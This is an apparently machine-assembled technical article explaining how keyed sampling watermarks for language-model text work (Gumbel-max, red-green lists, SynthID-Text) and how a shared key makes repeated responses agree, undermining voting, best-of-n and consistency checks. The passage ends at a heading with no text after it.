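# Text watermarks and the independence of repeated AI responses

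## How a secret key can mark text, and why overseers sample a model more than once

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with the secret key can test for it. Providers want watermarks so that they can later tell which texts came from their models, and some now mark whatever their newest models write. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* describes Anthropic's use of them. The designs in commercial use change only the source of the random numbers used to pick each word, not the model itself.

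Those random numbers also let a language model answer the same question differently each time. People who oversee models ask for ten or twenty answers, count how many agree, and treat the agreement as evidence. That works if the answers are independent, like repeated throws of a die. Once a secret key supplies the numbers, answers may agree merely because they share the key, an effect called coupling. Whether a provider can mark its text without making this evidence less reliable depends on details of how the model turns probabilities into words.

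### Tokens, probabilities and the draw

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (Aaronson, 2022) puts the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models at about 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. A token with logit z gets probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all tokens. Lowering T, the temperature, widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and raising it narrows the gap.

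Once the neural network has computed the probabilities, a separate and much simpler program, the sampler, draws one token at random according to them and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end, and the complete output is one response.

The draw matters much more at some positions than at others. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Scott Aaronson gave the example of "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT puts more than 99% of its probability on "hill". After "The weather today is", a dozen words would fit. The usual measure of how open the choice is is entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. A watermark that works through the draw needs entropy, because a draw with only one possible outcome can't carry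 a signal.

### Numbers computed from a key

To mark text, a provider replaces the sampler's random numbers with the output of a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and some data and returns numbers that look random. The same key and data always give the same numbers. *Watermarking for Generative Models* (Mantri and Wang, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard definition of a pseudorandom function as a family of functions, one per key, each quick to compute for anyone who has the key. Without the key, no efficient program can tell such a function from a truly random one with an advantage greater than 2^(−λ), where λ is a security parameter. The key must be at least λ bits long, because otherwise a program could guess it.

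For each candidate token v in the vocabulary, a watermark's function computes a number r_v between 0 and 1 from the key, the candidate and the few tokens just before it, usually the last h tokens of the text. Those h tokens are the keyed context. Choosing tokens with these numbers is called keyed sampling. Working systems often use something faster than a full cryptographic function. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark from Meta, multiplies the integer codes of the candidate, the context tokens and the key by large primes, adds the products, scrambles the bits and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

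The width h is a compromise. A detector has to recompute the context from the text it is given, so one changed word spoils the numbers at its own position and at the h positions after it. A smaller h limits this damage, but the same contexts then recur more often, with the same numbers each time. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, found that narrow contexts made models repeat themselves, in the worst settings until the text was unusable. Aaronson told AXRP that his prototype used runs of five tokens, four of context plus the new one. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, also uses four tokens of context, according to Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*.

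The key and the last few tokens determine the numbers completely. Nothing in that list identifies which response the sampler is working on.

### The Gumbel-max rule

There remains the matter of turning the keyed numbers into a token without disturbing the model's probabilities. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, found a rule for this in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI, where the engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype. If p_v is the probability that the model gives to token v, the sampler picks the token with the largest value of

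r_v^(1/p_v).

A small probability gives a large exponent, which shrinks any number between 0 and 1. So an unlikely token is chosen only when its keyed number is very close to 1, while a likely token can be chosen with a moderate one.

Suppose the text so far ends in "The weather today is", and the model allows three continuations with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows how the choice is made with two different sets of keyed numbers, as two different keys might produce. The keyed numbers are invented for this example.

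| Token | p | r, first key | r^(1/p) | r, second key | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 0.40 | 0.047 |
| grey | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.65 | 0.116 |

Under the first key, the sampler writes "grey", the least likely of the three. "Grey" needed a number above about 0.815 to beat the other two, and it got one. Under the second key, the sampler writes "mild".

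Over many keys, the rule chooses each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. Fernandez and colleagues give a short proof. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln r follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, which is the waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average. Dividing by p_v gives a waiting time Z_v = −ln(r_v)/p_v with rate p_v. The token with the largest r_v^(1/p_v) has the smallest Z_v, so the rule chooses the token whose event occurs first. The density for token v being chosen at time z is p_v exp(−p_v z), for its own event occurring then, times the product of exp(−p_u z) over all other tokens u, for their events coming later. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to p_v exp(−z), whose integral from zero to infinity is p_v.

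The name comes from an equivalent form of the rule, in which the sampler adds the noise term −ln(−ln r_v) to ln p_v and picks the token with the largest sum. This noise follows a Gumbel distribution.

The proof is correct, but it averages over keys, which doesn't describe a provider who has fixed one key. With the first key in the table and the same context and probabilities, the sampler writes "grey" every time. The word looks like an ordinary draw with a one-in-five chance to an outsider who sees one response, but someone who sees "grey" in all ten of ten responses would conclude that the model gives it nearly all of its probability.

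### Detecting the mark

The detector needs the text and the key. It needs neither the prompt nor the model, because it never uses the probabilities p. For each token it recomputes the keyed number r of the token that actually appears, and it adds up

S = the sum of −ln(1 − r) over the tokens.

In a text that does not depend on the key, each r behaves like a uniform random number, so each term follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum over n tokens then follows a Gamma distribution with parameters n and 1, whose mean and variance both equal n. In a marked text, the terms tend to be larger because the sampler favoured tokens with high r.

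The size of the excess depends on how uncertain the model was about each token. A derivation in Fernandez and colleagues implies that a marked token to which the model gave probability 1/m scores 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m on average. A token with probability 0.5 therefore averages 1.5, one with probability 0.2 averages about 2.28, and a certain token averages exactly 1, the same as unmarked text. The average over the three weather words is about 1.78.

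Because the distribution for unmarked text is known exactly, whoever runs the detector can choose its false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly flags. For a text of 100 tokens, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at a score of about 125. If all 100 choices were as open as the weather example, a marked text would score about 178 on average, and the detector would rarely miss it. If only ten were that open and the other ninety were certain, the average would be about 108, and the detector would miss most such texts. Predictable text is also harder to detect under Aaronson's own theorem, as he described it to AXRP, because the number of tokens needed grows with one over the square of the average entropy per token. It grows only logarithmically with the confidence required. In his 2022 lecture, he estimated that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal.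 Text with almost no entropy, such as a list of the first 200 primes, gives almost no signal at any length.

The exact distribution assumes that token scores are independent, which is often untrue of real text. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each under ten keys, for a million tests per setting, where earlier work had checked about 500 texts. With the usual normal approximation, false positives were far more common than predicted, partly because the approximation was inaccurate and partly because text repeats itself. A bulleted list, for example, contains the same few tokens over and over. Each repeat produces the same keyed numbers, so the detector counts one chance result many times. One unwatermarked passage, scored with a different watermark, got a result with nominal odds of 10^21 to 1 against it. Using the Gamma distribution and scoring each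 combination of context and token only once brought the observed rates into line with the theory for every h above zero. Repeated contexts can therefore be mistaken for evidence of a watermark even within a single text.

### Red-green lists and plain determinism

The watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) changes the token probabilities and leaves the draw random. The program hashes the preceding token, uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token before the softmax. A detector counts the green tokens and flags a text if the count is too high. With a cut-off of four standard deviations, the false positive rate is about 3 in 100,000. This method alters the probabilities of even a single response. If "grey" were the only green word of the three and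 δ were 2, its probability would rise from 20% to 65%. Fernandez and colleagues compared the two approaches on six benchmarks of questions, mathematics and code. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters averaged 20.5% without a watermark, 20.4% with Gumbel-max and 19.1% with a mild red-green list. At 30 billion parameters, the gap between the two watermarks narrowed to half a point. The comparison graded only one response per question, so it doesn't show how either method affects a set of responses.

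Keyed sampling also differs from the kinds of determinism familiar to programmers. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, and users who choose that setting expect identical answers. With a key, the temperature may be 1, the chosen token may have a probability of only 20%, and a change to any of the last h tokens changes the pseudorandom values used to choose the next one. Fixing a random number generator's seed also makes a run repeatable, but the user can change the seed to get a different response. With keyed sampling, a new seed has no effect because the choice depends on the provider's key, which the user cannot change.

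### What overseers do with repeated responses

Here, a request means one call to a model that asks for K responses to the same prompt. Guo and colleagues list the main uses of these responses and note that all of them assume K independent draws from the model's distribution. The invented cases below use simple arithmetic to show where this assumption enters.

The simplest use of repeated sampling is self-consistency voting, in which a program samples several worked solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer. This helps because independent mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers or be outvoted. If each response has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of eleven independent responses is right about 75% of the time. The majority is right only 60% of the time if all eleven are copies of one response.

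Best-of-n selection also samples several candidates, but it keeps the one chosen by a judge, such as a set of software tests or a second model trained to give scores. This helps only because the candidates differ. A model that solves a task on 30% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time, but ten identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

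Other methods measure how much the answers differ. The simplest measure is the vote share, the fraction of the K responses that give the most common answer. More elaborate methods group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. Both use the spread of the sample to estimate the spread of the model's probabilities, which works only if the draws are independent. In the weather example, two independent draws agree 38% of the time, but two draws that use the same keyed numbers always agree, and a user would read that as certainty.

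Disagreement between responses can also be a sign of falsehood. A checker samples several more responses to the same prompt and compares the first response's statements with them. A date or name the model made up tends to differ between responses, while one firmly supported by its training data tends to recur, so the checker flags statements that the other responses contradict. This assumes that made-up details can vary independently in each response. If the keyed numbers repeat, the same made-up date can appear in every response, and the checker will count each copy as support.

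## How a shared key makes separate responses agree

Keyed samplers such as the one in vLLM don't use any information about which response they are generating. Two responses whose last h tokens match therefore get the same keyed numbers, which causes every form of coupling.

### Identical from the first token

Suppose a program requests ten responses to one prompt, and the sampler takes its contexts only from the response, as it does by default in vLLM. The response has no text before the first token, so the sampler fills the context with a placeholder, which is the same for all ten. The prompt is also the same, so the model computes the same probabilities each time. The Gumbel-max rule uses only these probabilities and keyed numbers, so all ten responses begin with the same token. They therefore have the same context and the same probabilities for the second token, and so on. Guo and colleagues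 prove by induction that the responses stay identical as long as no context repeats.

A repeated context is one that occurred earlier in the same response. When a context repeats, samplers such as vLLM's draw the next token with true random numbers, and the detector leaves that token out of its score. This practice, called within-response deduplication, prevents the same set of keyed numbers from being used twice in one response. The random draw is also the first point where the ten responses can differ. A long explanation will usually repeat some run of four tokens, but a short answer rarely does, so ten short answers are usually identical throughout.

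Anthropic's description of its own watermark, in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), is consistent with this. Anthropic writes that the key and a few preceding words determine which word the model picks, so "overcast" might appear in one sentence and "grey" in the next. This variety comes from the preceding words, so it disappears where those words are the same. Anthropic compares the method to a board game whose players read their dice rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen digit. The comparison works well for a single response but is slightly misleading for repeated ones, because a sampler that works from contexts has no randomly chosen starting point. Players in two games with the same opening moves would read the same digits. Anthropic does not mention what Claude does when a context recurs, so its account doesn't show how far ten of Claude's responses would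 agree.

### Why responses fall back into step

A provider can easily make responses diverge by drawing the first few tokens with true random numbers, and a user can do the same by putting a different random string in each prompt. However, the responses often become coupled again later.

Suppose h is 4, and one response to an arithmetic problem adds up the boxes first while another starts by multiplying. Their texts differ, so their contexts differ and their draws are unrelated. Then both write "So the answer is". If each of those words is one token, these four words are the context for the next token in both responses. The keyed numbers are therefore the same at the one position that decides the answer.

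Guo and colleagues state the general rule in their Proposition 1. Suppose every response produces the same run of at least h tokens just before a decision, and the decision's context has not occurred earlier in either of two responses. Then both responses use the same keyed numbers at the decision, whatever they wrote before the run. Changing the prompt does not affect this, because the prompt is not part of the context. Nor does true randomness at the start, if it ends before the run begins.

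Such shared template runs are common in settings where people sample repeatedly. A program that counts answers as votes has to find them first, so people instruct the model to end with a set phrase or to return JSON, a data format in which a fixed field name and fixed punctuation come just before the answer. As a result, the responses have the same context just before the answer.

So far the two responses have had the same probabilities at the decision. If their earlier reasoning has pushed the probabilities apart, the same numbers can still produce different answers. Guo and colleagues give a lower limit on the chance of agreement under the Gumbel-max rule,

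(1 − TV)/(1 + TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose one response gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. TV is then 0.1, and the two agree at least 82% of the time. Independent draws would agree 36% of the time. At the other extreme, one chain of reasoning may have settled firmly on 12 and another on 15. TV is then 1, the lower limit is zero, and the key cannot force the answers together. Mathematical problems are often like this, since most of the work happens before the final phrase.

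### How much agreement the key adds

For the simpler case where both responses face the same probabilities, Guo and colleagues derive an exact formula. Let S be the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws agree. Let ρ be the probability that two responses reach the decision with the same context and that this context has not appeared earlier in either response. Let κ be the probability that two responses with the same context also use the same keyed numbers. With a single fixed key, κ is 1. The remedies either lower κ or avoid reusing the numbers altogether.

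With probability ρκ, then, the two responses share their numbers and must agree. Otherwise they draw independently and agree with probability S. Adding the two cases gives

P(agree) = S + ρκ(1 − S).

The product ρκ is the share of natural disagreement that the key removes. Guo and colleagues measure this share and call it "agreement inflation".

The same reasoning applies to the vote share. If an answer has probability π, its vote share among K independent responses has variance π(1 − π)/K. Coupling multiplies that variance by

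1 + (K − 1)ρκ.

Dividing K by this factor gives the number of independent responses that would estimate the probability equally well. The table gives this number for answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for which S is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

| ρκ | Chance that two responses agree | Variance factor for K = 10 | Ten responses are worth | Any number of responses is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
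| 0 | 0.38 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

When every response shares one fixed key and the same template run, agreement rises from 0.38 to 1, and ten responses provide only as much information as one. Even mild coupling, at a ρκ of 0.1, removes nearly half of the sample's information.

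For simplicity, the formula assumes that the answer is a single token and that the two draws are independent whenever they don't use the same numbers. Guo and colleagues point out that different contexts when the answer is chosen don't quite guarantee this independence, because one response's context may have occurred earlier in the other, which would have used the same numbers there. Short answers after a fixed phrase come close to meeting these conditions. Long reasoning meets them less well, so the formula is only a guide there.

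To check the formula without the noise of a real model, Guo and colleagues simulated a toy model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Each response began with 12 random tokens, to make the responses differ, followed by a fixed run of tokens and then one decision with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They generated 3,000 requests of ten responses each, with a new key for every request, and measured agreement inflation.

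| Length of the fixed run | Inflation with h = 2 | Inflation with h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | −0.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 token | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 2 tokens | 99.4% | not tested |
| 3 tokens | not tested | 1.2% |
| 4 tokens | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 6 tokens | not tested | 100.0% |

When the run is one token too short, the context still includes one random token, which two responses share only once in 64 times, or 1.6%. One more token in the run couples the responses almost completely. The missing 0.6 points at h = 2 arise because a two-token context sometimes appears by chance in the random opening, and deduplication then makes the decision truly random.

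Real text has no such clean threshold. Guo and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-7B reason before answering trivia questions from TriviaQA, and varied the length of the phrase before the answer. Even when the phrase was a single token, inflation was 44% for h = 2, 28% for h = 4 and 9% for h = 8. The responses had often already stated the answer in their last sentence of reasoning, after wording they happened to share, and this wording acted as another template run. With h = 8, inflation roughly doubled, to 15–19%, once the phrase was long enough to fill the context. The increase was clearer in another model, Ministral-3-8B, where inflation rose from 2–3% to 10–11%. A wider context therefore makes shared runs rarer, but even a context of eight tokens did not eliminate them.

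### Why more responses do not reveal the true probabilities

When responses are independent, collecting more of them shrinks the variance of the vote share towards zero, because the variance is proportional to 1/K. Under coupling, the variance approaches ρκπ(1 − π) as K grows. For example, if an answer has a true probability of 50% and ρκ is 0.25, the vote share has a standard deviation of at least 25 percentage points around the truth, however many responses the user collects. Ten independent responses would have a standard deviation of about 16 points.

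With full coupling, sampling more responses doesn't change the vote share. A key that produces "grey" in ten responses out of ten will produce it in a thousand out of a thousand. Asking new questions doesn't necessarily cancel the error either. If the responses all follow the same answer template, the context just before the decision is the same, and the same candidate tokens get favorable numbers each time.

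Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, calculate how far the sampler's distribution is from the model's when the keyed numbers are fixed. The Gumbel-max rule then puts all the probability on one token v, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1 − p_v, where p_v is the model's probability for v. The rule picks v for a fraction p_v of keys, so the average distance over keys is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the 1 − S in the agreement formula. For the three weather words, it is 0.62.

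They also looked for the effect in real text, using 1,000 prompts with 100 responses to each. For each prompt, they measured the size of the gap between the average quality of the watermarked responses and that of the unwatermarked ones. In translation, where they used BLEU to score overlap with a reference translation, two sets of unwatermarked responses differed by 0.8 points on average, while Gumbel-max responses differed from unwatermarked ones by 5.6. Even a strong red-green list, which deliberately distorts every response, had a smaller gap of 3.8. Yet when they graded one response per prompt, Gumbel-max text was as good as unwatermarked text. This is possible because the key happens to raise quality for some prompts and lower it for others, and these differences average out over a thousand prompts but not over a hundred responses to the same one.

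### What happens in real requests

Guo and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, at temperature 1 and with the watermark that comes with vLLM, to generate ten responses to each of 600 TriviaQA questions and 600 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of requests for which all ten responses were identical. In the third column of figures, vLLM also treats a context as used if it overlaps the prompt, so that the opening tokens are truly random. In the last column, each prompt contains its own random string.

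| Task and format | No watermark | vLLM default | Random opening | Random string in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36 | 99.9 | 36 | 81 |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 2 | 88 | 20 | 41 |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 0 | 99 | 91 | 42 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0 | 23 | 3 | 4 |

The 36% in the first row is the rate without the watermark, since ten independent responses will also match when a model is sure of a short answer. The watermark raises it to 99.9%, so a user can no longer tell from matching responses which questions the model is sure about. For Ministral-3-8B, the watermark raises the rate from 5% to 99.6%.

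A truly random opening makes repeated short answers fully independent, because the opening is the whole answer. It hardly helps on TriviaQA when responses are in JSON, probably because they open with fixed punctuation and a field name, which use up the true randomness before the model has a real choice to make. The random string in the prompt still leaves 81% of short answers identical, because it changes the model's probabilities only slightly and doesn't change the keyed numbers.

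Counting identical responses misses much of the coupling on GSM8K, because two solutions can differ by one word and still reach the same answer because they used the same keyed numbers. In a second set of runs, with their own sampler, Guo and colleagues found that only 4% of plain GSM8K requests to Qwen2.5-7B produced identical responses, but the fixed key removed 29% of the disagreement between answers. Across five models and three benchmarks, including a harder set of mathematics problems, the share removed ranged from 10% to 95%. The overlap in four-token runs between pairs of responses averaged 19% without a watermark and 73% with the fixed key. Accuracy and confidence estimates also got worse, though the size of the decline did not always match these figures.

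SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Claude's watermark adapts, instead runs the candidate tokens through a series of keyed contests, 30 in the version that Guo and colleagues built. When models reasoned before answering TriviaQA questions, it gave ten identical responses to 27% of requests, averaged over the five models, compared with 67% for the fixed-key Gumbel-max sampler. That is less coupling, but SynthID-Text still removed 44% of the disagreement between answers. The test used open models and a research implementation, so the figures for a commercial assistant could differ.

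### The same effect in longer answers

In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues tested answers of 200 tokens, which are longer than trivia answers. They took 100 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for plain explanations, and had Llama 3.1-8B answer each one 100 times at temperature 0.7. They measured repetition with self-BLEU, which scores how much the answers to one question repeat each other's short word sequences, from 0 for no repetition to 1 for complete repetition. For a fair comparison, they set each watermark to a strength at which the detector recognised 95% of marked texts with a false positive rate of 1%.

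At that fixed strength, the watermarks with the best text quality had the least variety. Gumbel-max was among the best in quality but also among the most repetitive. Methods such as red-green lists, which shift the probabilities a little for every key, kept more variety but lost some quality.

Gloaguen and colleagues also explain why, and their explanation suggests the repetition is more than an oversight in one design. They treat watermarking as an optimisation problem in which the designer maximises the detector's score while limiting how much the text is distorted. The limit can apply to every possible set of keyed numbers, or only to the average over all sets. If it applies only to the average, the best choice for each set is to put all the probability on a single token, because other sets can favour other tokens and keep the average distortion within the limit. They prove that, with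 continuous scores, the optimal watermark under an average limit is deterministic. Gumbel-max is the optimum when the average distortion must be zero and the scores follow a Gumbel distribution. The proof covers watermarks that work one token at a time and detectors that add up a score for each token, which includes most practical designs but not the fully cryptographic ones. Within that family, a provider who wants the strongest watermark with no average distortion gets a sampler that has no randomness left to make a second response differ from the first.

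### Three meanings of "distortion-free"

Providers and researchers call watermarks like Gumbel-max distortion-free, which is correct by one definition. Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels of this guarantee.

The weakest guarantee is that, averaged over keys, the sampler chooses any single token with the probability the model gives it. The short proof with waiting times showed this for Gumbel-max.

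At the next level, the guarantee covers a whole response. Averaged over keys, each possible text x appears with exactly its original probability:

P(x) = E[P(x | key)],

where E stands for the average over keys. This does not follow from the guarantee for single tokens, because a response that used the same keyed numbers twice would have a link between two of its own tokens. Within-response deduplication removes that link. Here the name for this level is distortion-free per response. Wu and colleagues call it "weakly distortion-free".

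The strongest level covers all the responses together. Averaged over keys, the chance of getting texts x₁ to x_K in one request must be the product of their separate probabilities:

P(x₁) × ... × P(x_K) = E[P(x₁ | key) × ... × P(x_K | key)].

A watermark that meets this condition is jointly distortion-free, and its responses are as independent as unwatermarked ones. Gumbel-max with a fixed key falls far short of the condition. In the weather example, "grey" would appear in both of two independent responses 4% of the time. When the responses share a context, it appears in both 20% of the time, because any key that produces "grey" in one response also produces it in the other.

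Guo and colleagues link the second and third levels with a bound. If a scheme follows an undistorted rule at every token, the total variation distance between its K responses and K independent ones is at most the probability that any pair of key and context repeats among the marked positions. If no pair ever repeats, the responses are exactly jointly independent. The bound is useful only when repeats are rare, and they are common in template runs.

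Which level a provider should promise is disputed. In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) favor the strictest, a condition from cryptography called undetectability. They write that guarantees about a single query "give a false sense of security", since people normally use a model over many rounds. Undetectability requires that no efficient program can tell the watermarked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, even if it can look up the model's probabilities and request any number of responses. A fixed-key sampler that takes its contexts only from the response quickly fails this test, because it gives the same number every time when asked ten times for a random number between one and a hundred.

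### Why keyed contexts must recur

How much this matters depends on how often keyed contexts repeat. Wu and colleagues argue that repeats, which they call key collisions, are inevitable with enough use because the supply of sets of numbers is finite. With one secret key, a sampler that uses the last h tokens has at most as many sets as there are sequences of h tokens. Some other designs key each draw to its position in the text, so they have only as many sets as the longest response has tokens, typically between 10,000 and a million. Others work through a fixed list of limited length.

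For samplers based on contexts, the way people and programs write prompts makes collisions common long before the possible contexts run out. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of four allow 10^20 sequences, far more than any user will ever see, but responses do not use them evenly. All ten responses begin with the same empty context, so the first collision comes at the first token of the second response. Later collisions come wherever the responses share a phrase.

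Some responses will share a secret key because the number of keys has to stay limited. Wu and colleagues argue that if every response had a new key, the detector would have to try them all. If a text unrelated to the watermark has a 1% chance of passing the test for one key, its chance of passing at least one of M tests is 1 − 0.99^M. That is about 10% for ten keys and 63% for a hundred, and it approaches 100% as M grows. A stricter threshold reduces these false positives, but it also makes the detector miss more watermarked text.

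They also prove that no watermark can be jointly distortion-free where collisions occur. Let q(v) be the probability of token v once the keyed numbers are fixed. The response-level guarantee requires the average of q(v) over keys to equal the model's probability p_v. Two responses that share the numbers both produce v with probability equal to the average of q(v)², and independence requires this to equal p_v². The difference is the variance of q(v) over keys, which is zero only if q(v) is the same for practically every key. In that case, the key has no influence on the text and the detector cannot detect the watermark. Any watermark at a reused context therefore makes the responses dependent to some degree.

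The theorem applies only at positions where the sampler reuses its numbers and still marks the token. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a new way of choosing keys from an unlimited supply might avoid collisions altogether. More limited fixes are also possible. Ten responses to one request need only ten different keys, even if the provider's whole traffic would need billions, and a sampler that recognises a reused context can leave that token unmarked.

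## The view that preserving each single response is enough

Google and the developers of vLLM have deployed watermarks designed to meet the middle level, distortion-free per response, and there is a good case for requiring nothing stronger.

If every possible text keeps its original probability when averaged over keys, then any property of a single text, such as whether it answers the question correctly or whether readers like it, keeps its original average too. Nobody has to test these properties one by one, because the guarantee covers even those that nobody has thought of. A provider may have only one key, but it has millions of conversations with different contexts, so an unlucky choice in one is offset by lucky choices in others. Most people also read only one response to each question, so it makes no difference to them whether a second response would have matched it. Detection is the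 purpose of a watermark, and stronger guarantees make it harder.

Google DeepMind built SynthID-Text on this reasoning. Dathathri, See and colleagues describe it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Nature, 2024). To their knowledge, it was the first watermark of its kind to run at scale.

### How a tournament picks a word

Like Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text starts from a secret key and the last four tokens. A pseudorandom function uses them to give every token in the vocabulary m scores, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, where m is also the number of rounds in a knockout tournament.

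The sampler first draws 2^m candidates from the model's own probabilities, using true random numbers, so a likely token usually appears several times. It then pairs them off. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first score in each pair wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The second round pairs the winners and compares their second scores, and so on until one token is left.

Suppose the sampler runs a three-round tournament for the weather sentence, where the model gives "mild", "cold" and "grey" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the three rounds, the key scores "mild" 0, 1, 0, "cold" 1, 0, 0 and "grey" 1, 1, 1. The sampler draws eight candidates, four of them "mild".

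| Round | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mild–cold, mild–grey, mild–mild, cold–grey | cold, grey, mild, cold (coin toss) |
| 2 | cold–grey, mild–cold | grey, mild |
| 3 | grey–mild | grey |

A second response with the same context would use the same scores but eight newly sampled candidates, so it could end up with a different word. This is why repeated responses depend on each other less under SynthID-Text than under Gumbel-max.

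The effect of one round is easy to calculate. In a match against a rival u, token v wins with probability (1 + g_v − g_u)/2, where g is the score for that round. Since v can fill either place in the match, the round changes its probability from p_v to

p_v(1 + g_v − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The next table applies this to the example.

| Token | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
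|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| grey | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

With these scores, "grey" wins 68% of tournaments, although the model gave it a probability of only 20%. Over many keys, g_v and ḡ both average one half, so the changes cancel and each token keeps its original probability. The changes cancel only if exactly two candidates compete in each match. Dathathri and colleagues also offer a version with more competitors, which leaves a stronger watermark but distorts the text.

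Two responses that share the scores in the example agree 52% of the time, compared with 38% for independent draws. More rounds leave less to chance. If two tokens are equally likely, the formula implies that after 30 rounds, the number in most of the paper's experiments, two responses with the same context and probabilities agree at least 89% of the time. (A literal tournament with 30 rounds would need about a billion candidates, but a program can update the probabilities round by round instead.)

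To detect the mark, a program recomputes the scores of the tokens that actually appear. The simplest test averages them. Unmarked text averages one half, and marked text averages more because the tournament favours high scores. In the first round, the winning token's score averages

1/2 + (1 − S)/4,

where S is the chance that two independent draws agree. That is 0.655 for the weather words and exactly one half when the model is certain. Later rounds add less, because each uses up some of the model's remaining uncertainty. The term 1 − S appeared earlier as the natural disagreement that a shared key can remove. Positions that leave the most evidence for a detector are therefore also the ones where a repeated context does the most harm to independence.

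Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel-max in texts of equal length, especially at low temperatures. Guo and colleagues found the opposite with their own implementation at temperature 1. Which scheme is easier to detect may depend on the temperature and the detector, since Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a detector they had trained on examples.

### A memory that lasts for one response

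Like vLLM, SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked when its context has already occurred in the same response. Dathathri and colleagues call this repeated context masking.

The algorithm from Dathathri and colleagues has a setting for the number of recent responses whose contexts the sampler stores. At 1, the sampler clears the stored contexts when a response ends. At 10, it also avoids reusing contexts from the previous nine responses for watermarking, and Dathathri and colleagues prove that any ten consecutive responses are then jointly distortion-free. The setting can also be infinite. Their paper therefore included a remedy for coupling, but they used a setting of 1 in most of their experiments.

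They say they chose this guarantee because weaker ones can reduce quality and diversity, while stronger ones can make detection harder and require more computation. They also disclose the loss of independence, writing that their choice preserves quality and allows good detection "while having some reduction to inter-response diversity". How much a longer memory would weaken detection depends on how often responses repeat each other's phrases.

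The published algorithm takes the context for the first token from the end of the prompt. Repeated responses have the same prompt, so ten responses to one question begin with the same scores, as they do in vLLM.

### What users and raters noticed

Google tested the watermark on live traffic in its chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equivalent number to the same model without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

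The rates are shares of the feedback users gave, so the effective sample is the number of people who clicked, which is smaller than 20 million. The result is still strong evidence that ordinary users did not notice a drop in quality, because random assignment rules out the obvious alternative explanations and the queries were whatever people asked.

In a smaller study, human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side. Gemma 7B, an open Google model, generated the answers to 3,000 questions from ELI5. The raters judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the five criteria, whether they counted ties or left them out. Automated benchmarks showed no significant difference either.

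The watermark also adds little computing time. On Google's hardware, 30 tournament rounds raised the time per token for the Gemma model from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. The percentage increase is smaller for larger models, because the tournament takes the same time regardless of the neural network's size.

### Why providers now mark text

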